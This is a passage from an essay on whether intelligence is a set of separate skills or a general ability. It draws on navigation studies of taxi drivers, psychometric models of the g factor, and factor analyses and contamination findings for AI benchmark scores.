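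London taxi drivers are a good group for testing this because they know one place extremely well. To get a licence, they have to learn the layout of more than 25,000 streets and thousands of places of interest, which often takes four years. In *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments*, Woollett and Maguire (2010) compared 20 licensed drivers with 18 other men from Greater London. The groups were similar in age, verbal IQ and abstract reasoning. Everyone watched four showings of a film of two overlapping routes through an unfamiliar Irish town and then took tests on it.

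| Test on the unfamiliar town | Taxi drivers | Other men |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes recognised correctly (out of 32) | 22.3 | 22.1 |
| Judging which of two landmarks is closer to a third (out of 10) | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| Error in putting landmarks in order along a route (lower is better) | 46.3 | 70.2 |
| Stretches of road on a sketch map (out of 16) | 9.1 | 5.4 |
| Junctions on a sketch map (out of 8) | 4.3 | 2.6 |

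The differences on the first two tests are small enough to be due to chance, but the other three are larger and statistically significant. The drivers remembered the scenery no better than the other men did. They were better at working out how the streets fitted together, so part of what they had learned in London was useful elsewhere.

Woollett and Maguire then showed the drivers routes through a part of London they knew, into which they had inserted streets photographed in Bath. They told the drivers that builders had replaced part of the area after some buildings collapsed. The change was much like rearranging Ana's cupboards. The drivers' sketch maps included only 34% of the stretches of road in the new parts, compared with 57% in the Irish town. On average, they drew only one of the three main junctions where the new streets met the old ones. Several said they couldn't link the new streets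 to the old ones, and some compared this to the trouble they had when the Canary Wharf business district opened.

Earlier research had found that taxi drivers took longer than other people to learn where sixteen objects were on a table. This task is arguably more like learning Ana's cupboards than finding a route is. In *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory* (2009), Woollett and Maguire also found that drivers had normal working memory but were worse than other people at forming and retaining some new associations. A column for places in general would therefore combine tasks that the drivers' expertise helps with and tasks on which they do worse than average.

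The drivers' advantage in the Irish town may not have come from their training, because people who choose this job and pass the exams may have been unusually good navigators already. Woollett and Maguire found no relation between a driver's years of experience and his scores. This suggests that years of driving after qualifying add little, though the evidence is weak with only 20 drivers.

If training did cause the advantage, the results support only a moderate version of the separateness claim. Navigation skills for different places are partly separate, because knowing London can interfere with learning somewhere new, but four years of learning London are still of some use in Ireland. The reporting claim holds as long as the matrix keeps the specific columns alongside the average. The identity claim also holds, but as a claim about broad abilities instead of task-specific skills.

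### Equal exposure

Another option is to keep specific tasks but compare only people with the same exposure to them. Ana and Ben could compete in the third house, or each could spend an hour looking around a new one first.

Psychologists do much the same with Virtual Silcton, a computer simulation of a university campus. *Learning the layout of different environments* describes the campus as about 500 metres across, with eight buildings to remember. People follow two routes that pass four buildings each, then two more that connect the first two. They then stand beside one building and point towards the others, and their score is how many degrees off they are. Pointing at random would give an average error of 90 degrees. Steven Weisberg, Nora Newcombe and colleagues have used the campus to study how differently people learn the same place.

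People differ a great deal even after the same tour. *This is not the way* tested whether an on-screen compass helps people learn the campus and found no sign that it does. The 27 people without a compass were off by an average of 25 degrees when they pointed to a building on the same route, and by 49 degrees, with a standard deviation of 21, when they pointed to one on the other route. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, about one person in six would be off by less than 28 degrees on the harder task, and about one in six by 70 or more. Unequal exposure to the campus can't explain these differences, because nobody had been there before.

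But people given the same tour can differ in their earlier experience. *Beyond small-scale spatial skills* compared geologists, psychologists and undergraduates on the campus. When they pointed to buildings on the other route, the geologists were off by 36 degrees on average, the psychologists by 47 and the undergraduates by 46. Geologists spend a lot of time reading maps and landscapes, which may have trained them. People who are good at this may also be more likely to become geologists.

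Childhood seems to matter as well. The best evidence comes from Sea Hero Quest, a mobile game in which players study a map and then steer a boat to buoys in the right order. *Wayfinding and path integration deficits detected using a virtual reality mobile app* reports a correlation of 0.44 between performance in the game and navigation on real streets, so the game measures some of the same skill. In 2022 Antoine Coutrot and colleagues published results for almost 400,000 players from 38 countries.

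On average, players who grew up in cities were worse at navigating than those who grew up elsewhere. *How the environment shapes our ability to navigate*, a summary by members of the same team, reports that this gap held for both men and women and throughout adult life. It was largest in countries such as the United States and Canada, where many cities are laid out on a grid. The team compared cities by their street network entropy, which is low if the streets run in only a few directions, as in Chicago, and high if they run in many, as in Prague.

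The effect also depended on the layout of the level. Players from cities with regular streets did better on regular levels, while those from irregular cities or from outside cities did better on irregular ones. People seem to have become good at navigating the kind of place they knew, because if growing up in Chicago simply made people worse at navigating, they should have done worse on every level. Families don't choose where to live at random, so the study can't prove that the streets caused the difference, but the streets are the most natural explanation.

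This makes equal exposure hard to achieve. The third house may be new to both Ana and Ben, but if it is laid out like Ben's childhood home, his 20-second lead partly reflects familiarity. Even in a house unlike any they had seen, they would differ in their experience of cupboards, labels and searching. Removing the effects of all previous experience would leave hardly any skill to measure. At best, we can make exposure equal in the respects that matter most and report what those respects were.

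Requiring equal exposure would also leave out many of the skills people care about. A surgeon and a bus driver will never have had the same exposure to operations, and a patient cares about the skill the surgeon has gained through experience, not how the two would compare as beginners.

Equalising exposure raises a more serious problem for the identity claim. We equalise exposure because we think unequal exposure makes the scores misleading, but if intelligence were just the scores, they could not mislead us about it. A defender could reply that only scores under equal exposure make up intelligence. This is consistent, but it needs a reason for choosing those scores, and the obvious one is that they are better evidence of an ability that Ana and Ben bring to the house. This reply strengthens the reporting claim, because a matrix is more informative if it records exposure alongside each score.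 The separateness claim is unaffected.

### Learning instead of performance

The remaining reply is to score how quickly people learn a house instead of how well they know it, much as Chollet's formula divides by experience. This handles the case of Ana's house, because her score there then counts only if we know how long she took to reach it.

But learning also depends on exposure. The taxi drivers and the other men saw the same film the same number of times, and the drivers learned more about the streets. When the new streets were part of London, the drivers learned less. On a measure of learning speed, the same driver would score as quick in one test and slow in the other, partly because of what he already knew. So this reply only partly solves the problem of familiarity.

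A defender who gives this reply also gives up much of the original model. They can still count fast learning as one more skill, but the most important scores then measure how well someone acquires skills. The reporting claim still holds, since a matrix can have columns for learning. The separateness claim may also hold, if people who learn houses quickly are no quicker than others at learning languages.

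Of the four replies, equal exposure is probably the best way to compare people's abilities, and learning speed is the best addition to it. Accepting the result changes the identity claim least, but it means calling a list of cupboard contents intelligence. The house argument therefore seriously weakens the identity claim as a claim about the ordinary meaning of "intelligence", but it barely affects the reporting claim.

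### Directions without a map

Researchers can control what a small AI model has seen much more precisely than what a person saw growing up. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network used in most chatbots, on journeys through Manhattan. Each journey was a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" and "north-east", and the training data included no map.

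Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained some of the models on the shortest routes between real taxi pick-up and drop-off points, and others on slightly varied short routes or on random wandering. All of them did very well on the ordinary test. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were drivable, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-route model were the shortest possible.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues then tried to draw the street map that the routes implied. The map from the model trained on random wandering contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They also forced the models to take detours by sometimes replacing a model's choice of turn with the legal turn it had rated least likely. With a 1% chance of replacement at each turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 66%. With a 10% chance, it fell to 6%. A commuter who has memorised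 the way to work but doesn't know the area might do about as badly when a road is closed.

The model trained on random wandering did much better. Even with a 75% chance of a detour at each turn, 51% of its routes were valid. Yet Vafa, Chen and colleagues concluded that none of the models had recovered the true map.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) show that this was wrong about the random-wandering model. They found a distinct pattern of activity inside the model for nearly every intersection. From these patterns, they could identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of the intersections. To check that the model used the patterns, they replaced one intersection's pattern with another's. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose a turn that was right for the new position, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection's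 pattern.

According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model had a good map of Manhattan but took bad routes because it sometimes lost track of its position. The patterns for different intersections overlap, and on long journeys far from the destination, the pattern for the true position can become so weak that a wrong one takes over. When the researchers strengthened the correct pattern after every move, success on their detour test rose from 63% to 72%.

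The 2024 conclusion may still be right about the models trained on short routes. By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-route model and 17.1% in the one trained on varied short routes. But Vafa, Chen and colleagues had used a different method to read the position from these models correctly more than 90% of the time, so it is uncertain how poor their internal maps are. The random-wandering model had also trained on 91 million journeys, compared with 2.9 million for the shortest-route model.

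On ordinary routes, the three kinds of model look almost equally good, just as Ana and Ben both take 10 seconds at home. Detours reveal a difference, which a matrix could record in a new column. But the scores could not show whether a bad route came from a bad map or from losing track of a good one. Beckmann and colleagues had to look inside the model to find out.

Other models have shown a similar gap between practised and new tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted orbits accurately even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it on a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet, to see whether it would apply Newton's law. Its force predictions instead implied a nonsensical law, which differed between sets of solar systems. Like the taxi models, this transformer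 was special-purpose, so the result is weak evidence about what the best general models of 2026 can do.

### Test questions already seen

Companies train large commercial models on so much public text that it often includes the questions later used to test them. Researchers call this contamination. It gives a model the same kind of advantage Ana would have in a contest to search her own house.

SWE-bench Verified was for some time a standard test of AI programming. It consists of 500 real problems from public software projects, and the model has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks.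 Given only one task's ID number, Gemini produced the task's description and solution, including the line numbers.

Such knowledge was especially useful because many of the tests were badly designed. Some required a particular name that the problem description never mentioned, so a model that had memorized the original solution could pass tests that an equally good programmer would fail. OpenAI concluded that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it the models had seen.

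In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) made code repositories less familiar to models without changing what the programs did. They reworded the problems, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it. The success rates of four models, including GPT-5.1, fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Renaming hurt performance more than any other single change. The models also took more steps, and spent over 80% of the extra steps searching the code for the right place.

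The changes might simply have made the problems harder. To check, Chen and colleagues made the same changes to problems that people had reported only after the models' release. Success rates didn't fall, although the models still needed more steps. This is good evidence that familiarity had raised the scores on the older problems. It is also evidence that the models didn't rely on familiarity alone, because they solved new problems in rearranged code about as often as in the original.

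*What's in a Benchmark?* reports a similar result from Liang and colleagues for OpenAI's o3-mini. The model fixed most of the problems in SWE-bench but did worse on problems from outside it. In both cases the score, like Ana's 10 seconds, reflects both exposure and more general skill.

Contamination doesn't always make one model look better than another, since all of them may have seen the same questions. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared 47 models' answers to 3,691 questions in their original wording and in a paraphrase. A model that had memorised a question should do better on the original. The two rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.997), and no model moved by more than three places. The method did detect contamination in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained on the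 answers to a maths test, which fell by as many as 17 places on the paraphrased version.

If Ana and Ben have both lived in a house for years, comparing them there is fair in one respect, although neither score is much of a guide to how they would do elsewhere. But Xiao and Cheng's result may not apply to the leading models of 2026. They studied older models, such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, and a model trained on paraphrases as well as originals could escape detection. Their method also can't measure contamination's effect on scores if it has raised every model's score by the same amount.

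A matrix of AI skills should therefore record when each test became public and when each model finished training. After abandoning SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less contamination. OpenAI later reported that the best success rate on SWE-bench Pro's public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. These percentages alone aren't enough to tell how much of the rise came from better programming and how much from familiarity with the problems.

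## Why scores on different tasks go together

The separateness claim is that skills are independent and that no general ability lies behind them. The positive correlations among mental tests are strong evidence against the first part but much weaker evidence against the second, because several quite different kinds of mind would produce the same correlations.

### Thomson's many small processes

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this point in 1916. He imagined a mind with a very large number of small, independent processes, which he called bonds. Each test requires a random selection of bonds, and two tests correlate because they happen to require some of the same ones. The idea is close to Thorndike and Woodworth's shared elements, and Thorndike later proposed a similar theory himself.

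Suppose the mind has 1,000 processes and each test requires a random 60% of them. A given test requires the same 600 processes in everyone, and people differ only in how well each process works. If each process has a variance of 1, a score that adds up 600 of them has a variance of 600. A second test also requires 600, and about 60% of those, or 360, will be among the 600 that the first test requires. Only the shared processes make the two scores rise and fall together, so the expected correlation is:

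$$r = \frac{360}{\sqrt{600 \times 600}} = 0.6$$

*A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) shows more generally that if two tests require proportions p₁ and p₂ of the pool, their expected correlation is the square root of p₁ × p₂.

Thomson's model fits the data as well as Spearman's factor model. In the invented example of four tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, a general factor produced six correlations, from 0.30 to 0.56. If the tests instead required 64%, 49%, 36% and 25% of Thomson's pool, the expected correlations would be the same, and every tetrad difference would still be zero. Yet few of the processes would be general. If ten tests each required a random 60% of the 1,000 processes, only about six processes would be common to all ten.

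### Shalizi's critique of g

In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi builds on Thomson's argument and makes a more careful objection to g than Gould's. If all the correlations between tests are positive, then mathematically every test must load positively on the leading factor. Finding such a factor therefore adds no information beyond the fact that the correlations are positive.

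The factor is often large, though the algebra doesn't guarantee it. Shalizi generated random sets of positive correlations among five imaginary tests. Over a thousand repetitions, a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average, slightly more than g usually accounts for in real tests. When he allowed only correlations below 0.5, the average was still 29%.

He then simulated a version of Thomson's model with eleven tests, the number in a widely used IQ test. Each test required between 1 and 500 abilities from a shared pool of 500, and between 1 and 500 more that no other test required. There were 2,766 abilities in all, every one independent of the rest, and only three of them were involved in all eleven tests. Shalizi gave the tests to 1,000 simulated people. One factor accounted for 48% of the variance, and a standard statistical check gave no reason to add a second. (This run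 was on the high side. The average over a thousand runs was 29%.)

Shalizi leaves open the possibility that a general ability exists. He compares factor analysis to a stopped clock, which may happen to show the right time but gives no evidence of what the time is.

The best defence of g starts with the discovery that people's scores on different tests are positively correlated. Shalizi's random correlations were positive because he made them so. He replies that psychologists design intelligence tests to correlate, and would never accept a new test that didn't correlate with the old ones. This is a fair criticism of commercial IQ tests, but positive correlations also appeared in Spearman's school data and in tests of abilities that Thurstone and Gardner had hoped were separate.

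Shalizi also expected that different sets of tests would yield general factors that agreed only by luck. Johnson and Bouchard had already found almost perfect agreement among three sets. Their finding is good evidence against Shalizi's view, but it doesn't favour Spearman over Thomson. Any large set of tests would draw on most of Thomson's pool, so the general factors would agree in his model too.

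Tredoux argues that Thomson assumed general ability without admitting it. Because any process in the pool can help with any test, he says, the pool is g cut into small pieces. The arithmetic partly supports him. If each test requires 60% of the pool, the total quality of a person's pool correlates with each test at the square root of 0.6, or about 0.77. People with more good processes would tend to do better on every test. It seems reasonable to call this total a general ability, and Thomson wrote in his obituary of Spearman that there probably was a general factor.

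But this defence keeps g by treating it as the sum of separate processes. Because the processes in Thomson's model are independent, nothing in it improves them all at once, and g causes good scores only in the sense that a team's total strength causes its wins. Defenders of the identity claim can accept a general ability of this kind.

### Mutualism

In Thomson's model the processes never affect one another. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that skills help one another to grow. A child with more words can follow more explanations, and a child who reasons well can work out what more words mean. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, write the growth of skill i as:

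$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i\sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\,\frac{x_i x_j}{K_i}$$

Here x is the level of a skill, a is how fast it grows, and K is the limit it would reach without help. M is how much one skill helps another. The first part of the equation describes growth that slows as the skill approaches its limit, and the rest is the help it gets from other skills. Growth stops when:

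$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j$$

Suppose Ana and Ben both have a limit of 40 for reasoning, but Ana's limit for vocabulary is 60 and Ben's is 40. Let M be 0.2 in both directions. Ben ends up with 50 for each skill. Ana ends up with about 71 for vocabulary and 54 for reasoning. She reasons better than Ben only because she learned more words.

If many children had limits for the two skills that were unrelated and equally varied, their vocabulary and reasoning would correlate at about 0.38. With more skills, much weaker links can produce correlations this high. If ten skills all help one another and M is only 0.08, any two correlate at about 0.58. Van der Maas and colleagues emphasise this because practice at one skill often does little for another. They also show that a version of the model with equal links produces exactly the same pattern of correlations as a single factor on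 which all tests load equally.

They illustrate the difference between the two explanations with thermometers and economic indexes. Several thermometers rise together because the temperature rises. In the mutualism model, g is instead like an economic index, which rises when many companies do well but only summarises their success.

Gilles Gignac has objected that if skills became correlated by helping one another, their correlations should be lower in very young children, yet g is stable from about the age of three. Van der Maas and Kan replied that the main premise of his criticism was wrong. The objection is still useful because researchers can check how strongly skills correlate in very young children.

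### Process overlap

*Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) explains the correlations with a theory between Thomson's and Spearman's. Every test requires several processes, as Thomson thought. But executive processes, which control attention and keep information in mind, are needed in far more tests than processes specific to one kind of material, such as words or shapes. Burgoyne et al. (2022) describe how this explains the broad abilities. Two verbal tests require the same verbal processes as well as the same executive ones, so they correlate more strongly with each other than with a spatial test.

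Thomson's original model has no such clusters. Shalizi admits that this is the model's biggest problem, because one factor fits his simulated scores very well but doesn't fully fit real intelligence test scores.

Executive processes also act as a bottleneck. According to *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, someone can make up for a weak verbal process with another verbal process, but can't make up for a weak executive process with a strong one. Suppose that to solve a puzzle, Ben has to keep three rules in mind (which he has a 50% chance of doing), ignore a misleading shape (90%) and rotate another shape (90%). If these chances are independent, he will solve the puzzle about 40% of the time. Perfect rotation would raise this only to 45%, while a 90% chance of remembering the rules would raise it to 73%. The same weakness would hold him back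 in arithmetic and reading.

In Kovacs and Conway's theory, g is a result of these overlaps. *What Is IQ?* concludes that an IQ score is an index of several abilities and doesn't measure a general one. But the theory gives little support to the view that skills are separate, since a few executive processes affect nearly everything a person thinks about. If one of these processes mattered much more than the rest, the theory would be hard to distinguish from a theory of general ability.

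### What would tell the accounts apart

Researchers can't tell from one round of test scores whether Thomson's or Spearman's model is right, however many people take the tests. *Measuring mental capacity* concludes that the two models are statistically indistinguishable, although they describe how the brain works in radically different ways. To decide between them, researchers have to run experiments or follow people over time.

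Training is the most direct way to test these explanations. If Thomson's tests share 60% of their processes, practice that strengthens those processes for one test should help a great deal with others. The weak transfer that Thorndike and Woodworth found is therefore hard for Thomson's theory to explain, unless practice mostly teaches tricks such as SF's running times. Kovacs and Conway's theory implies that strengthening someone's weakest executive process should help with many tests, while strengthening a process that wasn't holding them back should do little. If mutualism is right, children who get extra vocabulary lessons should later begin to pull ahead in reasoning too, while adults whose skills have stopped growing should show much less of this effect.

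The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck argued against Thomson's model that a brain injury sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest. This would be surprising if each ability depended on hundreds of processes that other abilities also used. It is less of a problem for Kovacs and Conway's model, because an injury could damage verbal processes alone. It does not refute Spearman's model either, since every score in that model also has a part that is specific to the test.

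Scores on different tasks could also go together for reasons unrelated to how minds work. Shalizi imagines three abilities in separate parts of the brain, with separate genes and no transfer between them. They could still correlate because good food, good health and good schools improve all three, and the general factor would then measure how good a childhood people had.

These explanations are compatible, and van der Maas and colleagues combine several of them in a single model. They are probably right to do so, because it is hard to design a test that requires only one process, and hard to believe that language never helps reasoning. So ordinary mental skills are not independent, but there may still be no single general ability behind them.

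### Why a correlation can't show that one agent is general

Even if a single cause did explain g, it would explain how people differ from one another. It wouldn't show that any one of them was good at many things. Consider two invented groups of three people:

| Group | Person | Chess | Arithmetic | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| A | 2 | 85 | 45 | 5 |
| A | 3 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
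| B | 1 | 71 | 70 | 69 |
| B | 2 | 69 | 71 | 70 |
| B | 3 | 70 | 69 | 71 |

In group A, every pair of tests correlates at +1, so the general factor is as strong as possible, yet everyone is excellent at chess and very bad at letters. In group B, every pair correlates at −0.5, although all three people are decent at everything.

Shalizi's analysis of cars is a real example. It covered ten facts about different models, such as price, weight and horsepower, and the leading factor mostly measured a car's size. A car with a high score on that factor isn't good at a wider range of things than other cars.

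*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposes measuring generality in one agent at a time. It arranges tasks by difficulty instead of comparing raw scores on different tasks. An agent is fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty, and that level is the measure of its capability.

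Let ψ(h) be the agent's success rate on tasks of difficulty h. Its capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve of ψ, and its generality is 1 divided by the spread, S:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh \qquad S = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2}$$

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10 and half the tasks at every level are chess problems. Ana solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder. A chess engine solves all the chess problems and nothing else, so its success rate is 50% at every level. Both have a capability of 5. Ana's spread is √(25 − 25) = 0, which makes her generality infinite. The engine's spread is √(50 − 25) = 5, so its generality is 0.2.

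Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to 496 people who each attempted 23 mazes. No single factor accounted for more than 12.3% of the variance, so there was no dominant general factor. Some people were still very general, though only across mazes. They reliably solved the easier mazes and failed only on the hard ones. In another test, 48 people and 12 programs continued or completed series of letters. Two of the programs did very well overall but were less general than most of the people. The programs solved difficult series based on regular steps through the alphabet but failed on some simple series of other kinds.

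The results depend on how researchers measure difficulty. Among 419 programs for classifying flowers, the most general program under one measure of difficulty was not the most general under another. It's also harder to rank a poem and a chess problem by difficulty than to rank two mazes. But this measure of generality describes the agent itself, which g can't do.

### Factor analyses of AI models

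Researchers have applied factor analysis to AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, as the mental tests. The early results disagreed. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of language models: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac found one general factor, while Ruan and colleagues needed several components. Ilić and Gignac called what their factor measured "achievement" instead of intelligence, because it resembled crystallised ability and they saw little sign of fluid ability. The *ADELE technical blog* treats the disagreement as a sign that the tests didn't cover enough. Psychologists took decades to assemble a broad range of tests for people, and AI may need a different range.

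Most of the later work has found one dominant factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found smaller links between particular tests. For example, tests of general knowledge and mathematics were more closely related than the general factor could explain, probably because the knowledge test included scientific and mathematical questions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) both report a single large factor across standard benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports one for creative work, such as writing stories, and this factor remains after controlling for the models' fluid reasoning. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* draws on a collection of 39 benchmarks but analyses only those created in 2023 or later.

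| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the main factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative areas | 81.5% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | those created in 2023 or later | about 50% |

These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because some come from factors and others from principal components, which usually account for more of the variance. Krakauer's figure is the highest, but it covers only five tests and the 19 models with a score on all of them. Most of the percentages are still higher than the roughly 40% typical of g in people.

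Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, also found a small second component of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". A component this small could be partly noise. In *AI Cartography*, an analysis of more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) warn that benchmark scores contain substantial noise.

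### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The strength of the main component is the reason Epoch AI thinks it can give each model one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks. Early and recent models have rarely taken the same tests, since old benchmarks become too easy and new ones replace them, so Epoch AI uses the overlaps. If model A took tests 1 and 2, and model B took tests 2 and 3, their results on test 2 connect all three tests to a single scale. The expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark of difficulty D follows an S-shaped curve:

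$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The number α is how steeply scores rise around that point.

The formula predicts models' actual scores well, which is evidence that one dimension is enough. The existence of the index isn't evidence of this, because the formula assumes it. Epoch AI also reports a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and individual benchmarks, but the index is made from those same benchmarks, so the correlations between pairs of benchmarks are more informative. Their median is 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different types, such as mathematics and coding.

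### Why AI models' scores correlate

The simplest explanation is that newer models are better at almost everything. If we tested children aged 4 to 14, height and vocabulary would correlate strongly because both increase with age. Krakauer checked for this by removing the average improvement over time from each benchmark. The main component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so release dates explain some of the pattern but far from all of it.

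Compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, may explain much of the rest. Two models released on the same day can differ greatly in size, and the larger one will usually do better on all kinds of tasks, so adjusting for release date doesn't remove this difference. If so, compute is like the good childhood in Shalizi's example, a cause that improves many separate abilities at once.

Krakauer also mentions that language models train on overlapping collections of internet text. But text that every model has seen can't by itself explain why some models score higher than others. Training text can explain the differences only if some models have more or better text, or learn more from it. A model that has learned more from internet text will probably know more law, chemistry and programming, even if these subjects have little to do with one another.

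The correlations also depend on which benchmarks and models are included. Developers all work to improve their scores on the same well-known benchmarks, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* suggests that many of these measure much the same thing. The analyses also leave out specialised programs. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaGo, which was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Adding a few such programs would lower the correlations, much as the chess engine did in the table of Ana, Ben and the two machines.

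Epoch AI describes two possible explanations, "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability improves a model's performance on apparently unrelated tasks. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but customers want models that can do everything, so developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent case, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

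Krakauer's results are weak evidence that abilities have become less unified over time. On four benchmarks, the main component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, 80% among seven from the middle of 2024, and 64% among four later ones. Over the same period, developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. But four models are too few to establish a trend, as Krakauer acknowledges. Models released close together also vary less in overall ability, which lowers correlations, as it did among Thurstone's able students.

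Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual test that no model has practised and checking whether scores on it correlate with general capability. But outsiders don't know what developers have trained their models on, so they can't tell which tests are unusual. Developers could run a better experiment. Unlike Thorndike and Woodworth, who studied people, they could start with two identical copies of a model, give one extra training in, say, programming, and compare the two on law, chemistry and chess.

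## Choosing the tasks and adding up the scores

A skill matrix gives no ranking until someone chooses the tasks and decides how much each one counts. These choices can change the ranking because not everyone who does well on one task does equally well on the others.

In the small table of Ana, Ben and the two machines, the AI assistant has the highest average, 64. Ana and Ben tie at 63, and the chess engine averages 20. Suppose we split searching an unfamiliar house into two tasks, one for kitchens and one for bedrooms, and all four agents score the same on each as they did on the original task. Ben now leads with 65, followed by Ana with 62.5 and the assistant with 60.8, even though no one's abilities have changed.

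A composite score is a weighted sum:

$$S_i = \sum_j w_j\, x_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

Here x is agent i's score on task j, and w is the task's weight. With five columns and equal weights, each w is 1/5. After the split, searching unfamiliar houses takes up two of the six columns, so its weight rises to 1/3 and every other task's weight falls to 1/6.

Splitting tasks into enough columns can put any of the four first. Two columns for Ana's house would put Ana ahead with 68.3. Seven columns for chess (openings, endgames and so on) would put the engine ahead, with 63.6 to the assistant's 61.8.

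One remedy is to fix the total weight of each group of tasks, so that houses count for 40% of the score however many columns they have. But someone still has to choose the groups. The weights can instead be calculated from the data, as in principal component analysis, but they then depend on which agents and tasks someone chose to include in the table.

Weights are much easier to defend when they reflect a specific purpose. Someone who wants help with letters and accounts can give chess no weight and choose the assistant. It is harder to say what purpose should determine the weights for intelligence in general.

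### Ranking without weights

One agent dominates another if it does at least as well on every task. The dominant agent's composite score can't be lower, whatever the weights, as long as none are negative. If neither agent dominates, each scores higher than the other under some choice of weights.

None of the four agents in the table dominates another, because each is best at something. Dominance appears only if we remove columns. Without the column for Ana's house, Ben dominates Ana, and without the chess column, the other three agents all dominate the engine. Adding a column can destroy dominance but can't create it, except between agents who were tied on everything.

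Dominance becomes rarer as a matrix gains tasks. If two agents are equally likely to be ahead on each of n unrelated tasks, the chance that one is ahead on all of them is 2/2ⁿ, or one in 16 for five tasks and about one in 524,000 for twenty. Positive correlations between tasks make dominance much more likely. If scores follow bell curves and every pair of tasks correlates at 0.5, the chance is 2/(n + 1), or one in three for five tasks and about one in ten for twenty.

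*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) reproduces the scores that Google published for four AI models on 17 benchmarks. Dominance holds in only one of the six pairs. Gemini 3 Pro beats its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on all 17 benchmarks. It also beats GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 16 each, but loses to them on SWE-bench Verified, by 0.1 and 1.0 points respectively. A difference of 0.1 could easily be noise, so dominance is probably too strict a test for real scores. Google chose the benchmarks itself, and a rival might have chosen others.

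### Averaging over every possible task

Including every possible task and weighting them all equally would give every agent the same overall score, though it might seem fairer. David Wolpert proved this for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved a similar result in 1997 for optimisation, the search for the best option. Researchers call such results "no-free-lunch" theorems.

A small case shows why they hold. Suppose Ana keeps her scissors in either the left or the right drawer. Ben sees where they are on two days and has to guess for the third. There are eight possible sequences. Whatever Ben sees on the first two days, two sequences fit it, one with the scissors on the left on day three and one with them on the right. Any rule he follows is therefore right in exactly four of the eight sequences, whether he always guesses that the scissors will stay where they were or always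 guesses that they will move.

Only the guess about day three counts. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that the theorem for learning covers only performance on cases outside the training data, and that the theorem for optimisation similarly assumes a search that never tries the same option twice.

The tie depends on treating all eight sequences as equally likely. If Ana puts the scissors back in the same drawer nine days out of ten, guessing that they will stay is right nine times as often as guessing that they will move.

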